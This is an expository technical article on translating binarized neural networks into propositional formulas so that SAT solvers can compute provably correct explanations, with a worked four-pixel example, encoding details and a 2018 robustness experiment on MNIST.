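# Provable explanations of binarized neural networks with SAT solvers: sufficient reasons and counterfactuals

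## Binarized networks, Boolean formulas and SAT solvers

A binarized neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and activations (the signals that pass from one layer to the next) take only two values, written −1 and +1 or 0 and 1. Engineers build such networks to save memory and power. A trained BNN that reads black-and-white images is also equivalent to a formula of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". A SAT solver, which is a program that either finds values that make such a formula true or proves that none exist, can therefore prove facts about the network's output on every possible image. Researchers in explainable AI use this to explain individual classifications and to prove that each explanation is correct.

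### Two questions about one image

Suppose a network trained to tell eights from all other digits correctly labels a handwritten 3 "not an 8". The image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white. A sufficient reason for the label is a set of pixels that, if left unchanged, guarantees "not an 8" whatever colours the other pixels take. No pixel can be dropped from the set without losing that guarantee. A counterfactual explanation is a set of pixels that changes the label to "8" when all of them are flipped from black to white or back, with no unnecessary flips. The flips can close the gaps on the left side of the 3, as a person would, or they can be a scatter of dots.

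Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues (2022) pose the two questions in similar words in *A Model-Agnostic SAT-based approach for Symbolic Explanation Enumeration*, and object that the best-known explanation tools answer neither. Those tools mostly return scores. SHAP, which is very widely used, gives each input feature (here, each pixel) a number for its share in the prediction, and software then displays the numbers over the image as a heat map. The calculation comes from game theory. It fixes some of the features, averages the output over the rest, then fixes one more feature and measures the change in the average. The added feature's score is a weighted mean of these changes over all sets of other features. A set of p features has 2^p subsets, as the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out, so in practice tools approximate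 the scores.

SHAP scores can be misleading even when they are computed exactly. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) describe a model with three features that outputs 1 whenever feature 1 equals 1. For such an input, feature 1 alone determines the prediction, and changing it is the only way to get a different one. Yet its SHAP score is 0, because fixing feature 1 raises the average output for some combinations of the other features and lowers it for others, and these changes cancel out. Features 2 and 3, which don't affect this prediction, score about 0.08 and −0.5.

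That model is a toy example chosen to expose the flaw, so it doesn't show how often heat maps of digits go wrong in the same way. The flaw may also be repairable, since *The Explanation Game* (2025) proposes a different way of computing Shapley scores that avoids such cases. But even a perfect ranking of the pixels would not tell us how many of the top pixels to fix so that the rest can take any value without changing the classification.

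Anchor, another popular tool, comes closer to answering which pixels settle the prediction. It returns a rule, a set of feature values that is supposed to fix the prediction with high probability, and it estimates that probability by sampling. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) checked such rules over the whole input space for boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees) on five tabular datasets. The share of Anchor's rules that failed the check, because some other input fitted the rule and got a different prediction, ranged from 3.0% to 99.7% across the datasets. For LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on random variations of the input, the range was 24.0% to 94.1%. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, tested Anchor on BNNs and found its rules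 fairly accurate on some datasets and rather inaccurate on others. Users cannot distinguish the accurate cases from the inaccurate ones using the tool's output alone.

### From pixels to a label

Most of the experiments use MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each an image of 28 × 28 = 784 grey pixels. Each pixel has to be converted to black or white before the logical analysis can start. Boumazouza and colleagues use a threshold of 127 on the scale from 0 to 255. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, add two layers in front of the network to do the conversion. This lowered accuracy by less than one percent, and the resulting network classified 95.7% of MNIST digits correctly.

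Each neuron in the first layer then holds one weight, −1 or +1, for every pixel. The neuron multiplies each pixel (also −1 or +1) by its weight and adds up the products. A pixel that matches its weight contributes +1 and one that differs contributes −1, so with n pixels and m matches the sum is 2m − n. If 500 of 784 pixels match, the sum is 216. *Binary Neural Network Implementation for Handwritten Digit Recognition on FPGA* (Ertörer and Ünsalan, 2025) explains why hardware designers like this method. An XNOR gate outputs 1 when two bits are equal, and a "popcount" operation counts the ones, so the layer needs no multiplication.

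Next comes batch normalization, which shifts and rescales the sum y:

z = α(y − μ)/σ + γ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that neuron's sums during training, and α and γ are numbers that training adjusts. All four are constant once training ends. Without this normalization, many neurons would output the same value for nearly every image. Finally, the sign function turns z into +1 if z is zero or more and −1 otherwise.

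Together, the three steps act as a vote with a threshold. Suppose μ = 40, σ = 20, α = 1 and γ = 0.5. Then z is zero or more exactly when y is at least 30. With 784 inputs, this happens exactly when at least 407 pixels agree with the stencil, so the neuron's output depends only on whether the number of agreeing pixels reaches 407.

Later layers repeat the procedure on the −1s and +1s they receive. The output layer computes one weighted sum for each label and, without applying the sign function, picks the label with the largest sum.

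In practice, BNNs are often only partly binary. Harary, Sharoni and colleagues (2026) note in *PiC-BNN* that typical designs keep batch normalization, the output layer and sometimes the input layer in full precision. Of these, only a full-precision input layer complicates the Boolean encoding. A layer can use real numbers internally as long as its inputs and outputs are binary, and the output layer can use them because only the ranking of its sums matters.

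### Why engineers build them

The design goes back to *Binarized Neural Networks* by Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016), who found a way to train networks with binary weights and activations throughout. Training adjusts weights by following derivatives, but the derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere. They therefore treated the derivative as 1 for values between −1 and +1, and kept a real-valued copy of each weight that accumulates small adjustments while the network computes with its sign. Their first layer still read 8-bit grey values, handled as eight binary images with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on. Work on explanations usually adds the restriction that the input is also fully binary.

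Their best MNIST network misclassified 0.96% of test digits, against 0.94% for a conventional network they list for comparison. One-bit weights take 1/32 of the memory of the usual 32-bit weights, and the network ran seven times faster on a graphics processor with a binary multiplication routine than with an unoptimized ordinary one. The saving is larger on reconfigurable chips (FPGAs), because a 32-bit multiplier uses about 200 units of logic and an XNOR gate uses one.

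BNNs are still best suited to small devices. The PiC-BNN chip of Harary and colleagues runs a network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. It reaches 95.2% accuracy on MNIST, classifies 560,000 images a second and draws 0.8 milliwatts. But accuracy varies considerably with the design, and the FPGA recognizer of Ertörer and Ünsalan, which has two hidden layers, reaches 84%.

On harder images, binarization still reduces accuracy, but much less than it used to. *SURGE* (2026), a training method, brings a binarized version of the image classifier ResNet-18 to 93.1% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, compared with 94.8% at full precision. On the much larger ImageNet collection it reaches 62.0% or 66.7%, depending on the training schedule, compared with 69.6% at full precision and 42.2% for the 2016 method. *Task-Oriented Communication with Hybrid-Precision Models* (2026)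 describes the remaining gap as persistent and observes that enlarging a BNN to close it reduces the savings that justified binarizing. Most BNNs in work on provable explanations are closer in size to the network on the chip than to ResNet-18.

### Clauses, and what a solver returns

Propositional logic works with variables that are either true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation: a, or ¬a ("not a"). A clause joins literals with "or", written ∨, and is true as soon as one of them is. A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) joins clauses with "and", written ∧, so all of its clauses have to be true together. SAT solvers normally take their input in this form. Here is a CNF formula with three variables:

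(a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (¬b ∨ c)

Let a and b mean that two given pixels are black, and let c mean that the label is "8". The first clause requires at least one of the two pixels to be black. The clause ¬a ∨ c is the standard way to write "if a, then c", since it is true exactly when a is false or c is true. So the formula also requires the label to be "8" if either pixel is black.

For this formula, a solver returns "satisfiable" and an assignment, such as a true, b false and c true. Anyone can check the result by finding a true literal in each clause.

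Adding a fourth clause, ¬c, requires the label to be something other than "8", and the solver now returns "unsatisfiable". If c is false, the clause ¬a ∨ c holds only if a is false, and ¬b ∨ c holds only if b is false, which leaves a ∨ b with no true literal. This reasoning rules out all eight possible assignments without listing them. It also proves that c is true in every assignment that satisfies the original three clauses. In general, to prove that a statement always holds, one adds its negation and has the solver derive a contradiction.

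Real solvers follow the same kind of chain, but a much longer one. When no value is forced, they guess one, and when a guess leads to a contradiction, they record a new clause that rules out the combination of values responsible. Solvers can handle formulas with several million variables and clauses, according to Boumazouza and colleagues, but size is a poor guide to difficulty, and there are much smaller formulas that no solver can solve.

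A "satisfiable" answer comes with an assignment that can be checked directly, but an "unsatisfiable" answer might be the result of a bug in the solver. Modern solvers therefore also write out their reasoning step by step for a separate, simpler program to check. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* that tools in the annual competitions for neural network verification have repeatedly produced wrong conclusions. Their own proof checking also exposed a bug in the BNN solver they were building.

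### The network as a Boolean function

A Boolean function takes a fixed number of true-or-false values and returns true or false. The network that separates eights from other digits is a Boolean function that takes 784 pixels and returns "8" or "not an 8". Each hidden neuron is also a Boolean function. A network for all ten digits amounts to ten such functions, one for each label.

In principle, a table with one row for every possible image would describe the function completely, and one could read any explanation from it. The table would have 2^784 rows, or about 10^236, and the PiC-BNN chip, at 560,000 images a second, would need more than 10^222 years to fill it in. Enumeration remains infeasible even when most of the pixels are fixed. To check whether 700 particular pixels determine the label, the chip would have to test all 2^84 combinations of values for the other 84, about 2 × 10^25,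 which would take roughly a trillion years. Random testing could find a counterexample, but it could not confirm that the 700 pixels determine the label.

A formula avoids the need for the table because its size grows with the number of neurons and connections. For five-layer networks on MNIST and two of its variants, the formulas of Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, which is large but within the range that solvers can attempt. Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues (2020) state in *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* that the formula's solutions correspond exactly to the network's valid pairs of input and output, so the translation into clauses loses nothing.

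We can then answer both questions about the handwritten 3 by running a SAT solver. To test whether a set of pixels guarantees the label "not an 8", we add constraints to the formula that fix those pixels at their actual colours and require the label "8". If the formula is unsatisfiable, the network won't output "8" however the other pixels are filled in. If it is satisfiable, the solver returns a filled-in grid that the network labels "8". To look for changes that flip the label, we fix every pixel outside a chosen region at its actual colour and again require the label "8". A satisfying assignment is then an altered image, which we can check by running it through the network. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no change confined to that region will make the network label this 3 an 8.

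## Translating a trained network into clauses

In 2018 Narodytska and colleagues published the first exact translation of a deep neural network into propositional logic. The translation expresses each neuron as a condition on how many of its inputs agree with its weights, then uses a standard construction to turn that condition into clauses. The clauses for all the neurons together make up the formula. Besides the variables for the pixels and the label, the formula contains one variable for each hidden neuron and a much larger number of auxiliary variables used to count the agreements.

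### A network small enough to check by hand

A small example network takes an image of 2 by 2 pixels, with x1 and x2 in the top row and x3 and x4 in the bottom row. A black pixel is +1 and a white pixel is −1. Three hidden neurons receive the pixels as input, and the network outputs 1 if at least two of these neurons fire (output +1), and 0 otherwise.

| Neuron | Weights for x1, x2, x3, x4 | Fires when |
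|---|---|---|
| h1 | +, +, −, − | at least 3 of x1, x2, ¬x3, ¬x4 are true |
| h2 | +, −, +, − | at least 3 of x1, ¬x2, x3, ¬x4 are true |
| h3 | +, +, +, + | at least 2 of x1, x2, x3, x4 are true |

h1 responds to a black top row above a white bottom row, h2 to a black left column beside a white right column, and h3 to black pixels anywhere. The last column of the table shows the result of the translation. Before the translation, h1 is described by its four weights and five real numbers from training: a scale α = 0.5, a mean μ = 0.9, a standard deviation σ = 2, a shift γ = −0.1 and a bias b = 0. The bias is a constant that some layers add to the weighted sum before batch normalization.

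### One threshold for each neuron

For h1 the weighted sum is y = x1 + x2 − x3 − x4. The neuron fires when the normalized sum is zero or more:

α(y + b − μ)/σ + γ ≥ 0

Only y depends on the image. As long as α is positive, we can move everything else to the right-hand side:

y ≥ μ − b − γσ/α

For h1 the right-hand side is 0.9 + 0.1 × 2/0.5 = 1.3. Batch normalization and bias have collapsed into this one number.

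The threshold of 1.3, the last real number left in the neuron, can then be rounded up to 2 without changing the network's output on any image. A sum of four terms, each +1 or −1, is always a whole number (here −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4), so it is at least 1.3 exactly when it is at least 2. Rounding the weights of an ordinary network, by contrast, would change its output on some images.

Training can also make α negative. Dividing an inequality by a negative number reverses it, so the neuron fires when y is at most the threshold, and the threshold rounds down. If h1 had α = −0.5 and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would be 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and the neuron would fire when y ≤ 0. This happens when at most two of its four literals are true, which is the same as at least two of their negations being true, so the condition can still be written as a minimum number of true literals.

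Two papers contain errors here that could mislead programmers. The 2018 paper rounds the threshold down for negative α but then refers back to the inequality with ≥. The 2020 paper by Narodytska and colleagues reverses the sign correctly in one equation but not in the next. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, print the rule correctly in both places. If α is zero, the sum has no effect, and the neuron outputs +1 for every image if γ ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise.

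### Weights become literals

A SAT solver knows only true and false, so each pixel needs a Boolean variable that is true (1) for black and false (0) for white. The old value of the pixel is twice the new one minus 1. Substituting this into h1's inequality y ≥ 2 gives

(2x1 − 1) + (2x2 − 1) − (2x3 − 1) − (2x4 − 1) ≥ 2

which simplifies to x1 + x2 − x3 − x4 ≥ 1. The minus signs are still in the way, since a solver can count true literals but cannot subtract them. But x3 and ¬x3 always add up to 1, so −x3 equals ¬x3 − 1, and likewise for x4. This gives

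x1 + x2 + ¬x3 + ¬x4 ≥ 3

An input with a positive weight becomes a plain variable, and one with a negative weight becomes a negated variable. A neuron with n inputs and a rounded threshold C fires when at least (n + C)/2 of these literals are true, rounded up if necessary. For h1, this is (4 + 2)/2 = 3. The same formula gives the 407 agreeing pixels needed by a neuron with 784 inputs and a threshold of 30.

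The complete statement about the neuron is

h1 ⇔ (x1 + x2 + ¬x3 + ¬x4 ≥ 3)

where ⇔ means "exactly when". A bound on the number of true literals is a cardinality constraint. A *reified* one has a variable of its own, here h1, that is true if the bound holds and false if it doesn't. The solver can use the statement in both directions: it can work out h1 from the pixels, or it can assume that h1 is false and conclude something about the pixels.

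We can give h2 the same constants as h1. For h3, any real threshold above −2 and no higher than 0 gives "at least 2 of 4", so very different batch-normalization constants can produce the same Boolean neuron. A weight of zero, which occurs in sparse networks, removes its literal. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at many positions in the image, so it produces one such constraint per position.

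A translation can go wrong if it assumes the wrong activation values. Jia and Rinard, as well as Yang and colleagues, use 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1. The two conventions are equally expressive, but their thresholds differ. If h1's four constants belonged to a network with pixels 0 and 1, the condition x1 + x2 − x3 − x4 ≥ 1.3 would require all four literals to be true instead of at least three.

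### Counting with clauses

Clauses have no built-in way to count, but for a neuron as small as h1 we can list the cases. If h1 is true, at most one of its literals is false, so every pair of literals contains a true one. This takes six clauses, such as ¬h1 ∨ x1 ∨ ¬x3. In the other direction, any three true literals make h1 true, which takes four clauses, such as ¬x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ x3 ∨ h1. For the neuron that needs 407 of its 784 literals to be true, this method would produce more than 10^234 clauses.

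Narodytska and colleagues instead use the sequential counter, a construction introduced by Sinz, in *Towards an Optimal CNF Encoding of Boolean Cardinality Constraints*. It goes through the literals one by one and keeps a running total. Call the literals l1 to ln and the required number k. The auxiliary variable r(i, j) is true exactly when at least j of the first i literals are true. After the first literal the total is at most 1:

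r(1, 1) ⇔ l1, and r(1, j) is false for every j from 2 to k

For each later literal i:

r(i, 1) ⇔ r(i−1, 1) ∨ li

r(i, j) ⇔ r(i−1, j) ∨ (r(i−1, j−1) ∧ li), for j from 2 to k

The second line covers the two ways a total can reach j. Either it had already reached j before literal i, or it had reached j − 1 and literal i is true. The last variable, r(n, k), is true when at least k of the n literals are true, and the encoding sets the neuron's variable equal to it.

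Here is the counter for h1 on an image in which every pixel except x3 is black:

| Literal | Value | At least 1 so far | At least 2 so far | At least 3 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | true | true | false | false |
| x2 | true | true | true | false |
| ¬x3 | true | true | true | true |
| ¬x4 | false | true | true | true |

The entry in the bottom right corner is r(4, 3), so h1 fires.

Each line of the recurrence translates into a few short clauses. Write r for r(i, j), p for r(i−1, j−1) and q for r(i−1, j). Then r ⇔ q ∨ (p ∧ l) becomes

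(¬q ∨ r) ∧ (¬l ∨ ¬p ∨ r) ∧ (¬r ∨ l ∨ q) ∧ (¬r ∨ p ∨ q)

The first two clauses make r true when it should be, and the last two make it false when it should be. Sinz designed the counter to forbid more than k true literals, which requires only the first direction. That version has (n − 1)k auxiliary variables and 2nk + n − 3k − 1 clauses. A neuron's output can be true or false, so its encoding needs both directions and roughly 4nk clauses. The first preprint of the 2018 paper by Narodytska and colleagues gave only the one-way clauses, which would prevent the total from ever passing the threshold. The later version has the recurrence given here.

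The counter is wasteful for h1. With it, the four-pixel network with three hidden neurons and an output has 46 variables and 123 clauses, compared with 8 variables and 36 clauses if we list the cases. The counter's advantage appears as neurons grow. The neuron that needs 407 of 784 literals takes about 319,000 auxiliary variables and 1.3 million clauses, which is a lot for one neuron but at least possible to write down. Krapivin, Przybocki and Subercaseaux reduce the number of clauses further in *Near-Optimal Encodings of Cardinality Constraints*.

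### The output layer

The output layer returns the label with the highest score, and the scores can include real-valued biases. The label depends only on which score is larger in each pair, so Narodytska and colleagues do not represent the scores themselves. For labels i and j, they introduce a variable d(i, j) that is true exactly when the score of i is at least the score of j.

This comparison is again a count. If a hidden neuron has the same weight for both labels, it adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out. If the weights differ, the neuron favours label i in one of its two states and label j in the other. Suppose the weights differ for t hidden neurons, and m of these are in the state that favours i. Each of the m neurons puts i ahead by 2 and each of the others puts it behind by 2, so the score of i minus the score of j is 2(2m − t) plus the difference of the biases. Label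 i is therefore at least level with label j when

m ≥ t/2 + (bias of j − bias of i)/4

and since m is a whole number, the right-hand side can be rounded up. The sequential counter then handles the comparison like any other neuron.

An example in the 2018 paper shows the effect of the biases. Two hidden neurons have weights +1 and −1 for the first label and −1 and +1 for the second, and the biases are −0.5 and 0.2. Both neurons count, so t = 2 and the bound is 1 + 0.7/4 = 1.175, which rounds up to 2. The first label wins only if the first neuron fires and the second does not. Without the biases, one favourable neuron would be enough for a draw.

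In the four-pixel network, label 1 has weight +1 for all three hidden neurons, label 0 has weight −1 for all three, and the biases are zero. The bound is then 3/2, which rounds up to 2, so at least two hidden neurons must fire.

The network outputs the label that wins all its pairwise comparisons. Ten digits make 45 pairs, but fewer are enough for many questions. To check whether some image gets a label other than "3", it is enough to compare "3" with each of the nine other digits and require that "3" loses at least once.

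### The network as a truth table

Four pixels allow only 16 images, so we can check the whole translation against a table. A pixel is 1 if it is black. The columns for h1, h2 and h3 give the number of true literals, with an asterisk if the neuron fires.

| x1 x2 x3 x4 | h1 (needs 3) | h2 (needs 3) | h3 (needs 2) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
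| 0 0 1 0 | 1 | 3* | 1 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 1 | 0 | 2 | 2* | 0 |
| 0 1 0 0 | 3* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 1 | 2 | 0 | 2* | 0 |
| 0 1 1 0 | 2 | 2 | 2* | 0 |
| 0 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 3* | 0 |
| 1 0 0 0 | 3* | 3* | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 1 | 2 | 2 | 2* | 0 |
| 1 0 1 0 | 2 | 4* | 2* | 1 |
| 1 0 1 1 | 1 | 3* | 3* | 1 |
| 1 1 0 0 | 4* | 2 | 2* | 1 |
| 1 1 0 1 | 3* | 1 | 3* | 1 |
| 1 1 1 0 | 3* | 3* | 3* | 1 |
| 1 1 1 1 | 2 | 2 | 4* | 0 |

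The output is 1 for six images. In all six x1 is black, and in addition either x4 is white or exactly one of x2 and x3 is black. The network therefore computes

x1 ∧ (¬x4 ∨ (x2 ≠ x3))

or in words, "x1, and (not x4, or x2 differs from x3)". This is hard to see from the weights. Pixel x1 has weight +1 in all three neurons, but so far that only makes it look important, not indispensable. It is indispensable because, when x1 is white, h1 needs x2 black and both bottom pixels white, while h2 needs x3 black and both right-hand pixels white. Those two demands contradict each other, and either one leaves too few black pixels for h3.

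### The same idea from hardware design

Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues independently found a translation and released it in October 2017 in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, a few weeks after the first preprint by Narodytska and colleagues. They treat the network as a circuit. Each neuron becomes a hardware module that compares inputs with weights, counts the matches and checks whether the count reaches half the number of inputs, which is the right bound when the threshold on the sum is zero. Existing chip-design tools then convert the circuit to clauses. Their networks have a bias input for each neuron, but the paper doesn't cover batch normalization, which moves the threshold away from zero.

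Cheng and colleagues add a way to share counting between neurons in the same layer. If two neurons have identical weights for some group of inputs, the circuit can count the matches in that group once and use the result twice. Finding the best groups is a hard problem, so they use a quick approximate search. On an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, sharing reduced the time for one query from 2 minutes 16 seconds to 54 seconds, but it lengthened a proof about a larger traffic-sign network from 31 to 41 minutes. They call their paper complementary to the other one, which concentrates on encoding a single neuron compactly.

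### What "exact" depends on

The steps above keep the translation exact, meaning that the formula's solutions are precisely the pairs of an image and the label the network gives it. But the formula describes the network as a mathematical function, and whether a proof also applies to the program that classifies images depends on a few details of that program.

Arithmetic close to a threshold needs the most care. Suppose h1's mean were 1.6 instead of 0.9. The threshold would then be exactly 2, and an image that makes three of the four literals true would give a normalized sum of exactly zero. Narodytska and colleagues define the sign of zero as +1, so h1 fires. If a program treated the sign of zero as −1, h1 would need all four literals to be true instead of three. The sign function in common numerical libraries returns 0 at zero, which is not a valid output in a binary network.

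Even with the right convention, rounding can make the formula disagree with the deployed network. Double-precision arithmetic cannot store 1.6 or 0.1 exactly. If the network evaluates 0.5 × (2 − 1.6)/2 − 0.1 from left to right, the result is about −2.8 × 10^−17 instead of zero, and the neuron does not fire. The same arithmetic gives exactly 2 for the formula's threshold, so the neuron fires in the formula. For the image with only x3 white, the solver would prove that the output is 1 while the program outputs 0.

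Such a coincidence requires a threshold that falls almost exactly on a possible value of the sum, which should be rare with trained constants. A simple remedy is to round the thresholds once, store the whole numbers in the deployed network and build the formula from the same numbers. Yang and colleagues define a BNN with whole-number biases from the start, so inference involves no floating-point arithmetic. Batch normalization usually adds a small constant to the variance before taking the square root, 0.00001 in Jia and Rinard's networks. The σ in the threshold has to include this constant, or the formula can differ from the network.

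Conventional networks have no comparable remedy, because any addition in any layer can introduce a rounding error. Jia and Rinard point out that exact verifiers leave these errors out to keep the problem manageable. An attacker can exploit this omission to construct a misclassified image for a network that the verifier has declared robust.

Ties between labels are another source of error. The 2018 encoding assumes that no two scores are equal. If two labels shared the highest score, both would win all their comparisons, and the formula would have no solution for that image because it allows only one answer. A proof that no image has some property would then not cover that image and could be wrong. The 2020 version uses one variable per pair of labels, which settles a tie in favour of the label with the lower number. This is correct if the deployed program breaks ties the same way. With weights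 of −1 and +1, two scores can tie only if their biases are equal or differ by an even whole number, so real-valued biases make ties unlikely. Ties are impossible in the four-pixel network because it has an odd number of hidden neurons, which cannot split evenly.

The formula also starts only after grey pixels have been converted to black and white. A black pixel in a solution stands for every grey value that the converter maps to black, and a proof about the black-and-white image covers all of them. But the converter must be the one actually in use, because a fixed threshold of 127 and the trained conversion layers of Narodytska and colleagues can turn the same photograph into different black-and-white images.

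A program that estimates what share of all images have a given property counts solutions, so each image must allow only one setting of the auxiliary variables. Wynn (2018) compared three common encodings in *A comparison of encodings for cardinality constraints in a SAT solver* and found that all of them allow multiple settings, sometimes a very large number. The two-way recurrence above allows only one, because the pixels determine every auxiliary variable. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) likewise defines the variables of the hidden neurons by two-way implications. Finding explanations requires only that the clauses have a solution exactly when some image has the property.

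### The 2018 experiment

Narodytska and colleagues tested their encoding on robustness, asking whether changing each pixel of a correctly classified digit by at most ε grey levels, out of 255, could change its label. They used MNIST and two harder variants, one with rotated digits and one with digits over patches of photographs. Their networks had four hidden layers, the first with 200 neurons and the others with 100 each, and an output layer. The networks classified only 71% of the images correctly on the first variant and 70% on the second.

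For each dataset, the researchers picked 20 correctly classified images of each digit, 200 in all, and allowed 300 seconds per image. They first let only half of the pixels change, the half that a heat-map method ranked as more influential, and then let all pixels change if this produced no misclassification. An image counted as solved if the program found a change that caused a misclassification or proved that none existed.

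The experiments compared three methods. The first passed the clauses to the SAT solver Glucose. The second gave the rounded inequalities, before their translation into clauses, to SCIP, an integer programming solver, which looks for whole numbers that satisfy linear inequalities. The third, a guided search, used the same clauses as the first but split the network after its first hidden layer. It proposed a changed image, checked whether the later layers could turn the resulting first-layer outputs into a wrong label, and if not, ruled out every proposal that would fail for the same reason.

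The table gives the number of images solved out of 200 and, in brackets, the average time in seconds for the solved ones.

| Dataset | ε | SAT | Guided SAT | Integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 180 (77) | 171 (34) | 130 (32) |
| MNIST | 3 | 187 (78) | 181 (35) | 148 (29) |
| MNIST | 5 | 191 (80) | 188 (36) | 165 (29) |
| Rotated digits | 1 | 179 (57) | 197 (14) | 125 (11) |
| Rotated digits | 3 | 193 (62) | 198 (14) | 155 (9) |
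| Rotated digits | 5 | 196 (63) | 198 (14) | 170 (11) |
| Photographic background | 1 | 191 (18) | 191 (13) | 143 (41) |
| Photographic background | 3 | 107 (44) | 119 (45) | 67 (53) |
| Photographic background | 5 | 104 (49) | 116 (47) | 70 (54) |

Over all nine rows, the plain SAT method solved 1,528 of 1,800 cases and integer programming solved 1,173. The average times for integer programming leave out all the cases on which it ran out of time, so its apparent speed advantage on the first two datasets may be misleading. The comparison is also as much between two particular solvers of the time as between two encodings.

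On the photographic backgrounds, plain SAT solved 191 cases at ε = 1, and 138 of them were proofs that no allowed change fools the network. At ε = 3 it solved 107 cases, of which only 20 were such proofs. The number of proofs fell partly because larger changes fool the network more often, but Narodytska and colleagues note that some proofs that succeeded at ε = 1 timed out at ε = 3. A solver can sometimes find one misleading image quickly even in a large space, but a proof has to rule out all of them.

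The largest formula had 3 million variables and 12 million clauses, more than twice the average size given earlier. Solvers with built-in counting and networks trained to be sparse have since made much larger problems tractable, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. They also make the encoding look slightly more compact than it is, because when each pixel may change by only a few grey levels, most pixels cannot cross the threshold between black and white, and the encoder can treat them as constants. If every pixel could vary and each first-layer neuron needed about half of its literals to be true, the counters for the 200 neurons in that layer would contain about 61 million auxiliary variables.

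## Sufficient reasons: pixels that fix the decision

A sufficient reason is a set of pixels that guarantees the label and from which no pixel can be dropped. To define it exactly, write f for the network, v for the image and S for a set of pixel positions. Then S is sufficient when

for every image x: if xi = vi for all i in S, then f(x) = f(v)

and S is a sufficient reason when this holds for S but for no smaller set contained in S.

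The four-pixel network outputs 1 exactly when x1 is black and either x4 is white or x2 and x3 differ (or both). It therefore outputs 1 for the image 1100, which has a black top row and a white bottom row. This decision has two sufficient reasons. One is {x1, x4}, because with x1 black and x4 white, the output is 1 for all four settings of x2 and x3. The other is {x1, x2, x3}, because with x1 black and x2 and x3 different, the output is 1 whatever the value of x4. There are no others, because every sufficient set must contain x1, since the output is always 0 when x1 is white, and a sufficient set without x4 must also contain both x2 and x3, since the output is 1 for a black x4 only if they differ.

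Background pixels can matter as much as the strokes, so some reasons look odd. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) trained small conventional networks to tell two digits apart, such as 1 and 3. The reasons they computed for a 1 did not follow its shape. Some 3s cover the whole area of the 1, so the stroke pixels alone cannot rule out a 3. The reason must also include background pixels where a 3 would have part of its stroke.

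### One idea, several names

Sufficient reasons are based on prime implicants, which logicians have long known. An implicant of a formula is an "and" of literals that makes the formula true whatever values the other variables take. It is prime if removing any literal would stop it from being an implicant. A sufficient reason is a prime implicant that the given image satisfies. In the four-pixel network, the statement "the output is 1" has three prime implicants: x1 ∧ ¬x4, x1 ∧ x2 ∧ ¬x3 and x1 ∧ ¬x2 ∧ x3. The image 1100 satisfies the first two, so these are its sufficient reasons. It does not satisfy the third, which requires x2 to be white.

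Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, used prime implicants to explain classifiers that calculate the probability of a label from a set of features, and called the result a PI-explanation. Later that year Ignatiev and colleagues did the same for neural networks and used the term "abductive explanation". Abduction is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would entail it; here the observation is the label and the hypotheses are the feature values. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, renamed PI-explanations "sufficient reasons". Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) confirm in a footnote to *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that all three names mean the same thing. Marques-Silva (2022), in the survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, calls a sufficient set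 that may still contain unnecessary pixels a "weak abductive explanation".

Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, in *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity*, use the similar term "global sufficient reason" for a condition that guarantees a label for any input that meets it. Unlike a sufficient reason, this condition does not refer to a particular image, and it can compare features with each other. For example, "x1 is black and x2 differs from x3" is a global sufficient reason for output 1, but no choice of fixed pixel values expresses it.

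### Necessary, influential and likely

Darwiche and Hirth call a feature value necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason. For the image 1100, only the black x1 is necessary. Flipping only one necessary pixel always changes the label, but flipping two necessary pixels together may not. The image 1101 has the single sufficient reason {x1, x2, x3}, so all three are necessary. Turning x2 white gives output 0, and so does turning x3 black. Doing both gives the image 1011 and output 1 again, this time because x1 and x3 are black and x2 is white.

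Influence scores give different information from sufficient reasons. If all 16 images count equally, the exact SHAP scores for 1100 are 0.45 for x1, 0.11 for x4, and 0.03 each for x2 and x3. This ranking is sensible, but it does not show that fixing x1 and x4 is enough to determine the label, or that x2 and x3 together can replace x4.

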